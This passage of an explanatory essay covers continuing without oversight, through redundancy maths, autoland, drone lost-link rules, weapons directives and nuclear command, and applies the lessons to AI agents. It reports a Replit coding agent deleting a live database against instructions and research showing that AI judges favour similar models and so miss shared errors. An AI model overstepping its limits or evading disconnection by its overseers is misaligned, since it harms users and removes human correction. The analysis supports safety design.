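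On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. This time Waymo had tracked the storm in advance, and it reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). This is close to the early withdrawal that Koopman recommended after the blackout. Even so, one car blocked traffic at the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

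## How a system can continue without contact

Stopping is sometimes more dangerous than continuing, as it was for Cassini during its engine burn. A controller that continues after losing contact with its overseers needs equipment that will work for as long as it continues, because nobody can notice or repair a breakdown. It also needs a mandate that still applies, meaning an instruction that an authorised person gave before contact was lost and that still fits the situation. For example, a delivery drone whose radio has failed may have working motors but no authority to fly on to its next customer.

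### Three units and a vote

The usual way to keep equipment working is to fit spares that run all the time. In triple redundancy, three units receive the same inputs and calculate the same output, such as a rudder angle, and a voter passes on the result that at least two of them agree on. If one unit breaks, the other two outvote it, so the system can issue the next command without first identifying the faulty unit.

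Let r be the probability that one unit works throughout the mission. Suppose for now that the units fail independently and that the voter never fails. The system works if all three units work, which has probability r³, or if exactly two do. There are three ways to choose the broken unit, each with probability r²(1 − r), so

R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

For r = 0.99, this gives 2.9403 − 1.9406, or about 0.9997. The trio fails in about 0.03% of missions, compared with 1% for a single unit.

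Voting stops helping when r falls to 0.5, where the formula gives R = 0.5 as well. Below that, the trio is less reliable than one unit, because two broken units outvote the good one. Any trio that nobody repairs eventually reaches this point. Suppose units fail at random, on average once in 1,000 hours. On a ten-hour flight, each has about a 1% chance of failing, and voting is very effective. After about 690 hours, each unit is as likely as not to have failed, and the trio has no advantage left. The trio's average life is a sixth shorter than a single unit's. Triple redundancy therefore suits a job with a known end, and anything longer needs someone to replace the broken units.

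### Faults that the copies share

The calculation applies only if the units fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one fault or event disables several units at once. Examples are a flood in the equipment bay, the loss of a shared power supply, and a programming mistake present in every copy.

A simple way to allow for this is to assign part of each unit's failure probability to causes that affect all the units together. Suppose that a tenth of the 1% is shared. The shared cause then occurs with probability 0.001, and each unit has a further 0.009 chance of failing independently. The probability that at least two units fail independently is 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³, or about 0.00024. Adding the shared cause brings the total to about 0.0012, roughly four times the 0.0003 expected if all failures were independent.

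| Share of each unit's failures that is common to all | Failures per million missions, three units | Failures per million missions, five units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | 10 |
| 1% | 392 | 110 |
| 10% | 1,241 | 1,007 |
| 50% | 5,074 | 5,001 |
| All | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Adding two units almost eliminates independent failures but does not reduce shared ones. If a tenth of a unit's failures are shared, adding more units cannot bring the rate below 1,000 failures per million.

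In hardware, engineers can keep the shared part small by separating the copies' wiring, power supplies and locations. Copies of a circuit also wear out at different times. But as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, redundancy that works for hardware doesn't automatically work for design faults in software.

Three copies of one trained model are close to the bottom row of the table. They have the same weights, the numbers that training sets, so given the same image of an unfamiliar junction, they compute the same answer and vote unanimously, even when it is wrong. Voting still protects against a burnt-out processor. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so their copies can disagree, and a vote helps on questions that the model usually gets right. If the model gives the right answer to a question 40%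 of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, then by the formula above, a majority vote of three has a 35% chance of being right, which is worse than asking once.

### Independent programmers and independent models

One possible remedy is to have separate teams each write a program for the same task. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed this "N-version programming" in 1978. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

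Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, shared failures would have occurred in about 127 cases.

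The students were told not to discuss the work, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Four of the 27 programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. In another shared fault, programmers testing whether three points lay on a straight line checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Alternatively, testing may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones.

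Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing if any of 241 results was wrong, and most of these results were intermediate steps. Two programs could therefore fail together in different ways, so the 1,255 cases don't show how often a voter would have output a wrong decision to launch. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to this one application, and thought that more versions might still deliver the required reliability if designers allowed for coincident errors. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two accused some of them of misstating what it had done.

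Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish that failures are independent in the most critical systems, where the required failure rates are extremely low. A program allowed to fail once in a billion hours would run for more than 100,000 years, on average, before failing.

Cost used to be the other objection to N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of one specification. Whether those versions fail independently depends on the models that write them, and the evidence on models is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models.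 On one set of four-option test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer resembled each other more, but the larger and more accurate models made strongly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that accounts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself. A second model that takes over from an absent human overseer may therefore overlook mistakes it would have made itself.

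Both studies mostly measured answers to short questions, so their percentages can't be used directly in the table above. It still seems safe to assume that the shared part is much larger for two language models than for two well-separated circuits, and it may be growing as models improve.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour a different kind of diversity, in which conventionally engineered components guard the learned ones. A hand-written guard will have faults too, but probably not the same faults as a neural network. Two dissimilar units are enough for a safe stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A system needs a third unit to keep operating after a disagreement.

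For an agent that writes text or code, even counting the votes is difficult. A voter can treat two rudder angles as equal if they differ by less than a degree, but two correct programs may share no lines, so something has to judge whether they are equivalent. In practice, this is often another model.

### Finishing an automatic landing

Automatic landing relies on redundancy for a short, well-defined period. On airliners such as the Boeing 757 and 767, three autopilots fly the approach together. The cockpit display shows "LAND 3" while all three are available and "LAND 2" when only two are. With two left, the system can detect a further fault but cannot outvote the faulty autopilot, so the autopilots may disconnect and leave the pilots to fly by hand in fog, close to the ground.

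If a landing requires all three autopilots and one fails, the aircraft climbs away if it is above the alert height, typically 100 to 200 feet above the runway, and continues the landing if it is below. An airliner at 140 knots on a normal glide path descends at about 12 feet per second, so it takes roughly 16 seconds to land from 200 feet. If the remaining equipment fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails within those 16 seconds is about 4 in 10 million. A heavy jet that tries to climb away from very low down keeps sinking for a moment first and may touch the runway. The designers of the 757 and 767 considered the decision to land settled by 200 feet, so below that height the display no longer changes from LAND 3 to LAND 2.

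If a controller's default action depends on the phase of the task, the controller must know which phase it is in. In February 2009, a faulty radio altimeter on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam showed a height of minus 8 feet while the aircraft was still almost 2,000 feet up. The automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle, as it is designed to do just before touchdown. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died in the crash.

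For some tasks, finishing is safer than stopping after a certain point, and designers can work out that point in advance. This reasoning applies when an aircraft loses its autopilot, an equipment failure that leaves two pilots on board to supervise, and it also applies when a system loses human oversight.

### Drones that lose their link

Drones often lose contact behind hills and buildings or at the edge of radio range, so their makers treat it as a normal event. A typical small drone first holds its position for a set time, since most interruptions are short. If the link doesn't come back, it climbs high enough to clear local obstacles, flies back to where it took off and lands. If it has too little charge for the trip, it lands where it is.

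How long a drone can safely wait for contact to resume depends on how long it needs to fly home. A drone that is 6 kilometres out, flies at 10 metres per second and has 18 minutes of charge, with 3 minutes required as a reserve, needs 10 minutes to return and can therefore wait for 5. A headwind of 4 metres per second cuts its ground speed to 6 metres per second and lengthens the return to nearly 17 minutes, so it has to use part of its reserve even if it leaves at once. A fixed waiting time that is safe in calm air could therefore leave the drone without enough charge to get home against the wind.

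Larger drones share the sky with other aircraft, so their operators agree on a lost-link route with air traffic control beforehand. In the United States, a drone that loses its link sends the transponder code 7400 to signal that nobody is controlling it. Air traffic controllers cannot give it instructions, but they can move other traffic out of its way as long as it follows the agreed route.

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It was programmed to return to its airfield if this happened. Instead it flew about 23 miles, into the restricted airspace around Washington, before its operators restored the link through another ground station and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software problem.

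The software that should have put the default into effect failed, although the engine and rotor were working and people had written the default by hand. A geofence, a programmed boundary that the aircraft may not cross, might have caught the mistake, but only if it did not depend on that software. A geofence that runs on the same computer as the lost-link procedure can share its faults, like the copies in a voting system.

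### Choosing targets after the link fails

Setting a mandate is harder for an armed drone, which may have to decide whether to attack after losing its link. US policy on this is in Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The original text explicitly addressed semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned platform and its communications degraded or failed, it could still attack targets that an authorised person had already chosen, but it was not to select and attack any others.

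The revised directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), drops that sentence, but two other provisions partly address the same situation. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from special review by senior officials only if it has no mode intended to operate as an autonomous weapon. A weapon designed to pick its own targets whenever its link failed would therefore normally need their approval before development and again before entering service, although the department can waive the review for urgent military need. Under the directive, every weapon it covers should also complete its attacks within the time and area that its commanders intended. If it can't, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator. A weapon without a link can only break off. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the limit on area, which the 2012 text did not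 have.

But an approved autonomous weapon may keep choosing targets without a link if it stays within those limits. By definition, it can do so without further human intervention once activated. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, observes that officials often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that the directive does not contain. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Human Rights Watch objects that it does so without defining which levels are appropriate. The directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure, but adds that minimising failure doesn't mean reducing risk as far as possible by never attacking. In effect, designers have to plan for losing the link but need not make the weapon stop when that happens.

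Even the stricter rule of 2012 had a weakness, since the situation around a target can change after a person has chosen it. Suppose an operator selects a military truck in an empty yard, the link fails, and twenty minutes later a bus parks beside it. The order to attack still stands, but the operator might no longer give it. A time limit reduces this risk by limiting how old the order can get.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The directive had no fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

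The same month, a U.S. Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would require ways for operators to supervise such weapons and to intervene or stop them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill also calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Those would help if the weapon's software goes wrong while the radio still works, but operators cannot take manual control without the radio, so someone must have decided in advance what the weapon does when contact is lost.

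### Four limits on continuing

The landing, the returning drone and the weapon differ in almost everything, but their designers limit what happens after the loss in similar ways.

| Case | Preset task | Boundary | Time limit | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing below the alert height | Finish this landing | One runway | About 16 seconds | Touchdown, to which the crew has already committed |
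| Drone that has lost its link | Return and land | An agreed route | Battery or fuel | None, if the landing site is clear |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Engage targets that an operator has selected | The area that commanders intended | The period that commanders intended | An attack on a selected target only |

The last column excludes only new irreversible actions, meaning those that nobody authorised while oversight was still working. It allows authorised ones, such as touching down or firing. The other limits support this one. A preset task leaves the machine less to decide, a boundary reduces the number of things it can harm, and a time limit stops it before conditions have changed too much.

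An autonomous weapon that continues to choose targets without contact still operates within a set boundary and time limit, but it no longer avoids new irreversible decisions, because each new target requires one.

### Whether an agent's task can have such limits

A general-purpose agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, a terminal and access to company accounts. Suppose a company asks one to translate 2,000 product descriptions overnight and save them in a separate folder, and the monitoring system crashes at midnight. The agent can reasonably carry on, because the job ends with the last description, the agent saves its work only in that folder, and somebody will check the translations in the morning before they go online.

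Now suppose the company has asked the agent to look after customer accounts. This job has no end, and each complaint may call for a refund, an email or a change to someone's records. The right decision depends on messages that had not arrived when the manager gave the instruction. The agent has a preset role but no preset task, so most of what it does after midnight will require new decisions.

In one respect, boundaries are easier to set for software than for aircraft, because an operating system can refuse a forbidden action. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had told it not to change anything. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from the live ones, so that the limit no longer depended on the agent following an instruction. But an agent's tools can often do more than their names suggest.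 A browser that can read a web page can usually also submit an order form. An agent that is allowed to run programs can start one that keeps running after the agent stops, so the boundary has to cover whatever the agent starts as well as what it does directly.

A time limit is simple to impose, for instance with passwords that expire, and AI companies' rules for their models have begun to mention such limits. But hours are a poor unit for the limit. An agent that edits a record every ten seconds makes 360 changes an hour, and a person who needs two minutes to check each change would take twelve hours to review them all. A limit on the number of unreviewed changes would reflect more directly how far the agent has got ahead of its overseers.

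Irreversible actions are the hardest to define for an agent. Deleting a file, for example, is irreversible only if there is no backup, and the agent may not know whether one exists. Designers can get around this by permitting only listed actions, such as reading, calculating, drafting and saving new versions, until the overseers return. Although this will block many harmless actions, even on the customer accounts the agent could still prepare replies and refunds for a person to approve. That is much less than the company assigned it, but it is probably as much of an open-ended role as an agent can safely continue.

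An agent may also lose contact with its overseers halfway through a task, when stopping does damage of its own. Databases avoid this problem by grouping related changes into a transaction and cancelling all of them if the transaction cannot finish, so a transfer never takes money from one account without adding it to the other. No such mechanism spans several companies. If an agent buys a non-refundable flight for its user and then loses contact, it cannot cancel the purchase, and if it stops there, the traveller may arrive without a hotel. The user could have settled this beforehand by authorising the whole trip up to a fixed price. Booking the hotel would then be part of a decision already made, like the touchdown of an aircraft below its alert height.

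## Nuclear weapons and the loss of communications

Nuclear planners have written default rules for lost contact since the 1950s, and they have chosen opposite rules. American bombers flying towards the Soviet Union turned back if they heard nothing. Soviet engineers built a fail-deadly system called Perimeter, which could pass on a launch order if the leadership in Moscow stopped communicating.

Both sides had good reason to fear losing command. Blair (2014), an analyst and former missile launch officer, describes declassified American studies which concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill American leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Silence from headquarters could therefore mean either that a nuclear war had started or that a telephone relay station had broken down.

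### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) expected only minutes of warning before a Soviet attack. Bombers still on the ground would be destroyed, but the warning might be false. The Air Force's answer was to separate the order to take off from the order to attack:

1. On warning, the bombers take off and fly towards their targets.
2. Each crew has a fixed point on its route, outside Soviet territory.
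3. If the crew has received a valid "go" word by then, it flies on to the target.
4. If it has not, it turns back, and needs no message to do so.

The Air Force called this concept "Fail Safe", later known as positive control. In *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* (1958, published by the State Department), the Air Force's chief reported that the "go" word had reached 95% of the aircraft in tests. In a real war, the other 5% would have turned back despite the order to attack. He expected better equipment to raise the share reached to nearly 100%.

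President Eisenhower approved the system the same year, according to *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001). Burr describes bombers orbiting at their fail-safe locations until they received orders to attack or return. Orbiting gives leaders more time to decide, but the crew still needs a default action for when fuel runs low.

Positive control keeps a loss of communications from causing an attack, but it does not protect against a false "go" message. In the 1962 novel *Fail-Safe*, an equipment fault sends such a message, and in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a mad base commander does. *The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010) describes the documentary that the Air Force made in response to these stories.

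Missiles cannot turn back, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* points out that they carry no mechanism for their owners to destroy them in flight. Burr quotes government planners who doubted in 1960 that the United States should fire "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone. They wanted sensors to confirm nuclear explosions first.

### Instructions for when the leaders are gone

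Britain keeps at least one submarine with nuclear missiles at sea at all times. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of each of the four submarines that carry these missiles, with instructions in case an attack has killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to decide in the prime minister's place. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after a series of checks indicates that the British government no longer exists. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of these checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air.

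The options he describes include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Only a small circle of people knows the full list of checks, and officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office. An enemy therefore cannot know whether a British submarine that has lost its government will attack or sail to an ally such as Australia.

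The United States instead authorized top commanders to use nuclear weapons if a major attack had begun and they could not reach the president in time (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). The authority lasted only until they could communicate with the president or a successor. President Eisenhower tightened the wording of the instructions several times because he feared that somebody might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

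The trigger was broader than a nuclear attack on American cities. If Soviet-bloc forces overran US troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear ones. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the Atlantic commander to try every available channel to find out whether the United States had come under attack. Once he had established that communications were impossible, he could assume that the country had been attacked. Censors have removed most of the document, so he may have had to meet other conditions.

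It is unclear how long these arrangements lasted. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that versions of them existed until at least the mid-1980s and presumably remained in force. When the Archive's appeal succeeded in 2001, the Defense Department apparently still objected to full release because some passages related to current war plans.

Blair's article also brought Perimeter to public attention. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and they described the following sequence:

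1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles and allows the station to act on its own.
2. Instruments at the station register a break in communications with the general staff and detect nuclear explosions nearby.
3. The station sends a launch order to special rockets in protected sites up to 600 miles away.
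4. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and transmit the order directly to the nuclear missiles, which fire without any action by local crews.

On 13 November 1984 the Soviet military tested this chain. A communications rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to Kamchatka 40 minutes after the first launch.

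Accounts differ on how much people still decide. In Blair's version, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest is automatic. A history of the system on Daily Kos (2009) describes three or four duty officers in a buried concrete globe who have the power to launch if the leadership has switched the system on, all lines are dead, and there is evidence of nuclear strikes. According to the same history, the Soviets also drew up plans for a fully automatic system but dropped them as too risky. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a report in *Wired*, mentions a single man with a launch button. The difference matters because officers with the power to launch might decline to use it, whereas a team that only operates equipment would have to sabotage it to prevent a launch.

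| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who decides after the loss | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| US positive control | No valid "go" word by the turning point | Nobody; the crew goes home | Whether a false order could have got through |
| British letters | Checks indicate that the government is gone | The late prime minister, or the commander if the letter allows it | The checks and the letters' contents |
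| US advance delegation | A major attack and no time or means to reach the president | A few senior commanders | How long it lasted, and what replaced it |
| Soviet Perimeter | Activation in a crisis, dead lines and nuclear explosions | A small duty crew | Whether the crew can refuse |

### Always and never

Military planners want nuclear weapons that always work when the right person orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these aims the "always/never dilemma". A lock that needs a code from the capital prevents a rogue officer from firing, but it prevents a loyal one from firing after an attack has destroyed the capital. British submarines have no such lock, so their crews can launch without a code from London.

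As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose that an officer fails to carry out a valid order 5% of the time, because of death, lost contact or refusal, and would join an unauthorised launch 1% of the time, and that officers fail independently of one another. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is general.

| Who has to act | A valid order fails | An unauthorised launch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
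| One officer | 5% | 1% |
| All of three officers | 14.3% | 0.0001% |
| Any one of three officers | 0.0125% | 2.97% |
| Any two of three officers | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Requiring all three officers makes an unauthorised launch 10,000 times less likely but nearly triples the risk that a valid order fails. Advance delegation is similar to the arrangement in the third row because it adds people who can act if the president cannot.

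The last row improves on a single officer in both columns, so it is possible to reduce both errors at once. As with triple redundancy, common causes limit the gain, since one bomb can kill three officers in a shared bunker and one false display can mislead them all. Even with separate bunkers and displays, planners eventually cannot reduce one error further without making the other more likely.

People also hesitate, which counts as a defect on the "always" side. During a command exercise in 1972, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button and checked with his defence minister that it was only an exercise. The account comes from a general who was there, in interviews released in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). A planner who wants retaliation to be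 certain would try to remove that hesitation, although it has also protected against mistakes.

### The dead lines of November 1961

Before dawn on 24 November 1961, a signal board at SAC headquarters in Omaha indicated a problem with the radars used to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. Officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs and found those lines dead too. Fryklund (1962) reported in *4-Minute Nightmare* that intelligence showed no Soviet preparations for an attack, but that it was supposed to be impossible for the duplicate circuits to fail at the same time. General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway.

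The lines came back after about four minutes, and there had been no attack. The fault had occurred at a point that all the backup circuits ran through. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames an AT&T switch, while Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, blames an overheated motor at a relay station. According to both, a bomber circling near the radar station at Thule, in Greenland, contacted the station by radio and confirmed that all was well.

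The officers' reasoning was sound if the circuits were independent. If each of three lines is dead for one hour in 10,000, all three are dead together for one hour in a trillion, and an attack is a much more likely explanation. If all three pass through a relay station that fails for one hour in 10,000, the silence is only weak evidence of an attack. SAC had been told that its circuits were independent, but they shared a relay station.

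Power's order was a good one under that uncertainty because it protected the bombers without committing them to an attack. Fryklund points out that even if they had taken off, they would have turned back unless they received a further order. However, a technician who had worked at Plattsburgh Air Force Base later told Phillips that the order arrived there as the highest alert, under which crews were to fly straight to their targets without waiting for the "go" word. A correction came before any of them took off. This is one man's recollection, but if he was right, a garbled message had removed the need for a further order at that base.

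Checking for explosions as well as lost communications helps only if the same fault cannot produce both signals. The US installed sensors near cities and bases, each linked to a display that turned red for a nuclear flash and yellow for a lost connection. During the large power cut of November 1965, all the displays for the affected area should have turned yellow, but Phillips reports that two turned red because of wiring errors. The government's emergency planning centre went on full alert.

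In January 1968 a burning bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed a few miles from the Thule radar. Its conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, the accident would have looked exactly like an attack. Phillips notes that the base's radio would have gone silent, the bomber that served as a backup relay would have vanished, and the bomb alarm would have shown red.

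### Submarine B-59

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US warships surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. Unaware of the torpedo, the Americans dropped practice depth charges to signal that the submarine should surface. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, remembered that the batteries were almost flat, temperatures were 45 to 60 °C and officers were fainting from bad air. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he says that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the general staff in Moscow and ordered the crew to make the torpedo ready, shouting, "Maybe the war has already started up there." After talking to Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and to the political officer, Savitsky decided to surface instead.

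Other accounts place the danger after the submarine surfaced. Ryurik Ketov, another submarine captain, told the National Security Archive (2022) that searchlights and gunfire from American aircraft convinced Savitsky he was under attack. In his account, Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer. Ketov was not aboard B-59. Arkhipov's only known public account does not mention the nuclear weapon directly and says nothing of his own part.

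The historian Svetlana Savranskaya says that two other officers would have had to confirm the order. But that check depended on who happened to be aboard, and Arkhipov was there as a member of the brigade's staff. In both versions, the crew could hear explosions or gunfire but heard nothing from Moscow, and the captain took the two together as evidence of war. An automatic rule that required both lost contact and nearby explosions might also have been triggered, unless its sensors could distinguish a practice charge from a nuclear blast.

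### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, the launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. Underground control centres regularly query each missile about its condition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these queries had gone out of sync and jammed the network. The crews isolated the problem and moved all the missiles to a single control centre. Investigators later traced the fault to a badly installed circuit card.

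An Air Force spokesman told Cronk that the centres had been receiving "unverifiable info" (*No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, 2010). Security teams spent several hours taking cameras to all 50 sites. The Air Force insisted that backup systems had worked throughout and there had been no danger of an unauthorised launch.

The missiles did nothing when they lost contact, as one would want. Blair was more worried about a second safeguard. In comments that the Union of Concerned Scientists quotes, he said the control centres had lost their ability to "detect and cancel any unauthorized launch attempts". Positive control still works when the link breaks, because a weapon without an order stays where it is, but a power to cancel is lost because somebody has to send the cancellation. The same goes for a software agent. If it needs approval before each payment,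 a broken link stops the payments, but if its overseers can only veto payments, the payments continue.

### Why threaten to retaliate after losing

By the time a submarine commander opens the prime minister's letter, retaliation can no longer save Britain. The argument for a retaliatory default is that the threat should deter the attack. An enemy that expects retaliation even after killing Britain's leaders has no reason to kill them in the hope of preventing it.

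How certain does the retaliation have to be? Let G be the attacker's gain if nobody retaliates, L the loss if somebody does, and p the probability of retaliation after the leadership is dead. If the alternative is peace with a value of zero, the attack is not worthwhile when

(1 − p)G − pL < 0, or p > G/(G + L).

If an attacker would lose 99 times as much from retaliation as it would gain from a successful strike, a probability of retaliation just above 1% is enough to deter it. On this reasoning, the uncertain contents of the British letters of last resort deter about as well as fully automated retaliation would.

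The calculation changes if the attacker expects to be attacked anyway. With G = 1, L = 99 and an expected value of −50 for waiting, the attack is unattractive only if 1 − 100p < −50, so p must exceed 51%. Deterrence is therefore weakest in a crisis when each side suspects the other of preparing to strike, which is also when a false alarm is most likely to look convincing.

The formula relies on the attacker's estimate of p, so the attacker has to know about the threat. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret, which defeats the purpose of a threat, a point already made in *Dr. Strangelove* about the film's doomsday machine. Two people who worked with the system told *Wired*, in remarks quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that its purpose was instead to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who trusted Perimeter to retaliate could wait to see whether the missiles were real, rather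 than fire at the first warning for fear of losing the ability to retaliate. Only the Soviet leadership had to know the system existed for this to work. The explanation is plausible, but the people who gave it have a reason to present their work favourably, and any benefit has to be weighed against the risk that Perimeter itself makes a mistake.

The threat also carries a moral burden that the formula leaves out. James Callaghan, British prime minister in the late 1970s, told Hennessy that he would have ordered retaliation if he had believed it necessary, but that he could never have forgiven himself if he had survived.

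### Proposals to automate retaliation

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online journal *War on the Rocks* that America needed a "dead hand" of its own. They wrote that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to recognise an attack, decide how to respond and send orders. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct US forces according to a set of planned responses. The president would choose those responses in advance, as a British prime minister does by letter.

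Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the idea within weeks. He was a strong advocate of military AI but made an exception for nuclear command. Critics also objected that missile submarines already solve much of the problem. They are hard to find and can wait for weeks, so the United States can still respond even if it does not do so within minutes.

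A learned system would have only simulated nuclear attacks to learn from. In November 1979 a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational computer, and American commanders saw a full-scale Soviet attack on their screens. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, it looked just like what the operators had been trained to expect. The commanders held back because satellites had not confirmed the attack after six minutes. A model trained on simulated attacks would probably have classified this one as real with high confidence.

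Ambiguous signals are also common. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that around 1979, the American warning centres held the lowest level of threat conference 1,500 to 2,000 times a year, or four or five times a day. Even if an automatic system wrongly launched in only one in a million of these cases, an error rate too low for anyone to demonstrate by testing, it would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every 500 to 670 years.

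Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment in a joint paper with the United States that year. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined these statements, and none of them is a treaty with inspections.

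These promises of human control also leave much undefined. Perimeter could satisfy one if three officers in a bunker make the final decision. A president who sees only an AI system's summary of the radar data also makes a human decision, but can't easily notice a mistake in the summary. During the false alarms of June 1980, caused by a faulty computer chip, duty officers could compare direct data from some of the sensors with the central headquarters' analysis of all of them. The American wording comes closest to protecting this kind of independent check, because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the order.

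### Which premises apply to other AI systems

The argument for retaliation assumes an opponent who knows the default rule and would otherwise choose to cut the link. There was no such opponent to deter in the San Francisco substation fire or the storm that flooded the city's streets. When faults cause most losses of oversight, a fail-deadly default carries the full risk of false triggers and provides almost no deterrence.

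Some AI systems do have such opponents. A thief may jam a security robot's communications, and an enemy may jam a drone's. But a defender can often remove the reason for the attack without threatening anyone, by keeping the robot's cameras recording and the doors locked. Nuclear planners had to rely on the threat of punishment because they had no dependable defence against a large missile attack.

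The argument also depends on the harm falling on whoever caused the loss of contact. An agent that keeps trading or deleting files after losing contact mostly harms its own users and bystanders. Worse, the people most likely to cut an agent's connection on purpose are its overseers, when they see it misbehaving. A default that makes disconnection harmful would deter them. The agent may also be unable to reliably tell their action from an attack, just as B-59's captain could not tell a signal to surface from an act of war.

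AI systems also rarely face the time pressure that nuclear forces do. A translation job or a batch of refunds can resume the next day. An AI system defending a hospital's network during an intrusion may have a stronger case for continuing without oversight, but it needs authority to block traffic for the next few hours, which is much more limited than authority to strike back at a suspected attacker.

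The limits that governments placed on emergency authority are easier to apply to AI agents than the nuclear threat itself. Eisenhower's delegation expired as soon as a commander could reach the president, and the Atlantic commander had to try every channel before concluding that none worked. An agent could likewise try its backup contacts before treating its overseers as absent, and give up any emergency powers as soon as one of them answers.

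## How a broken link is detected

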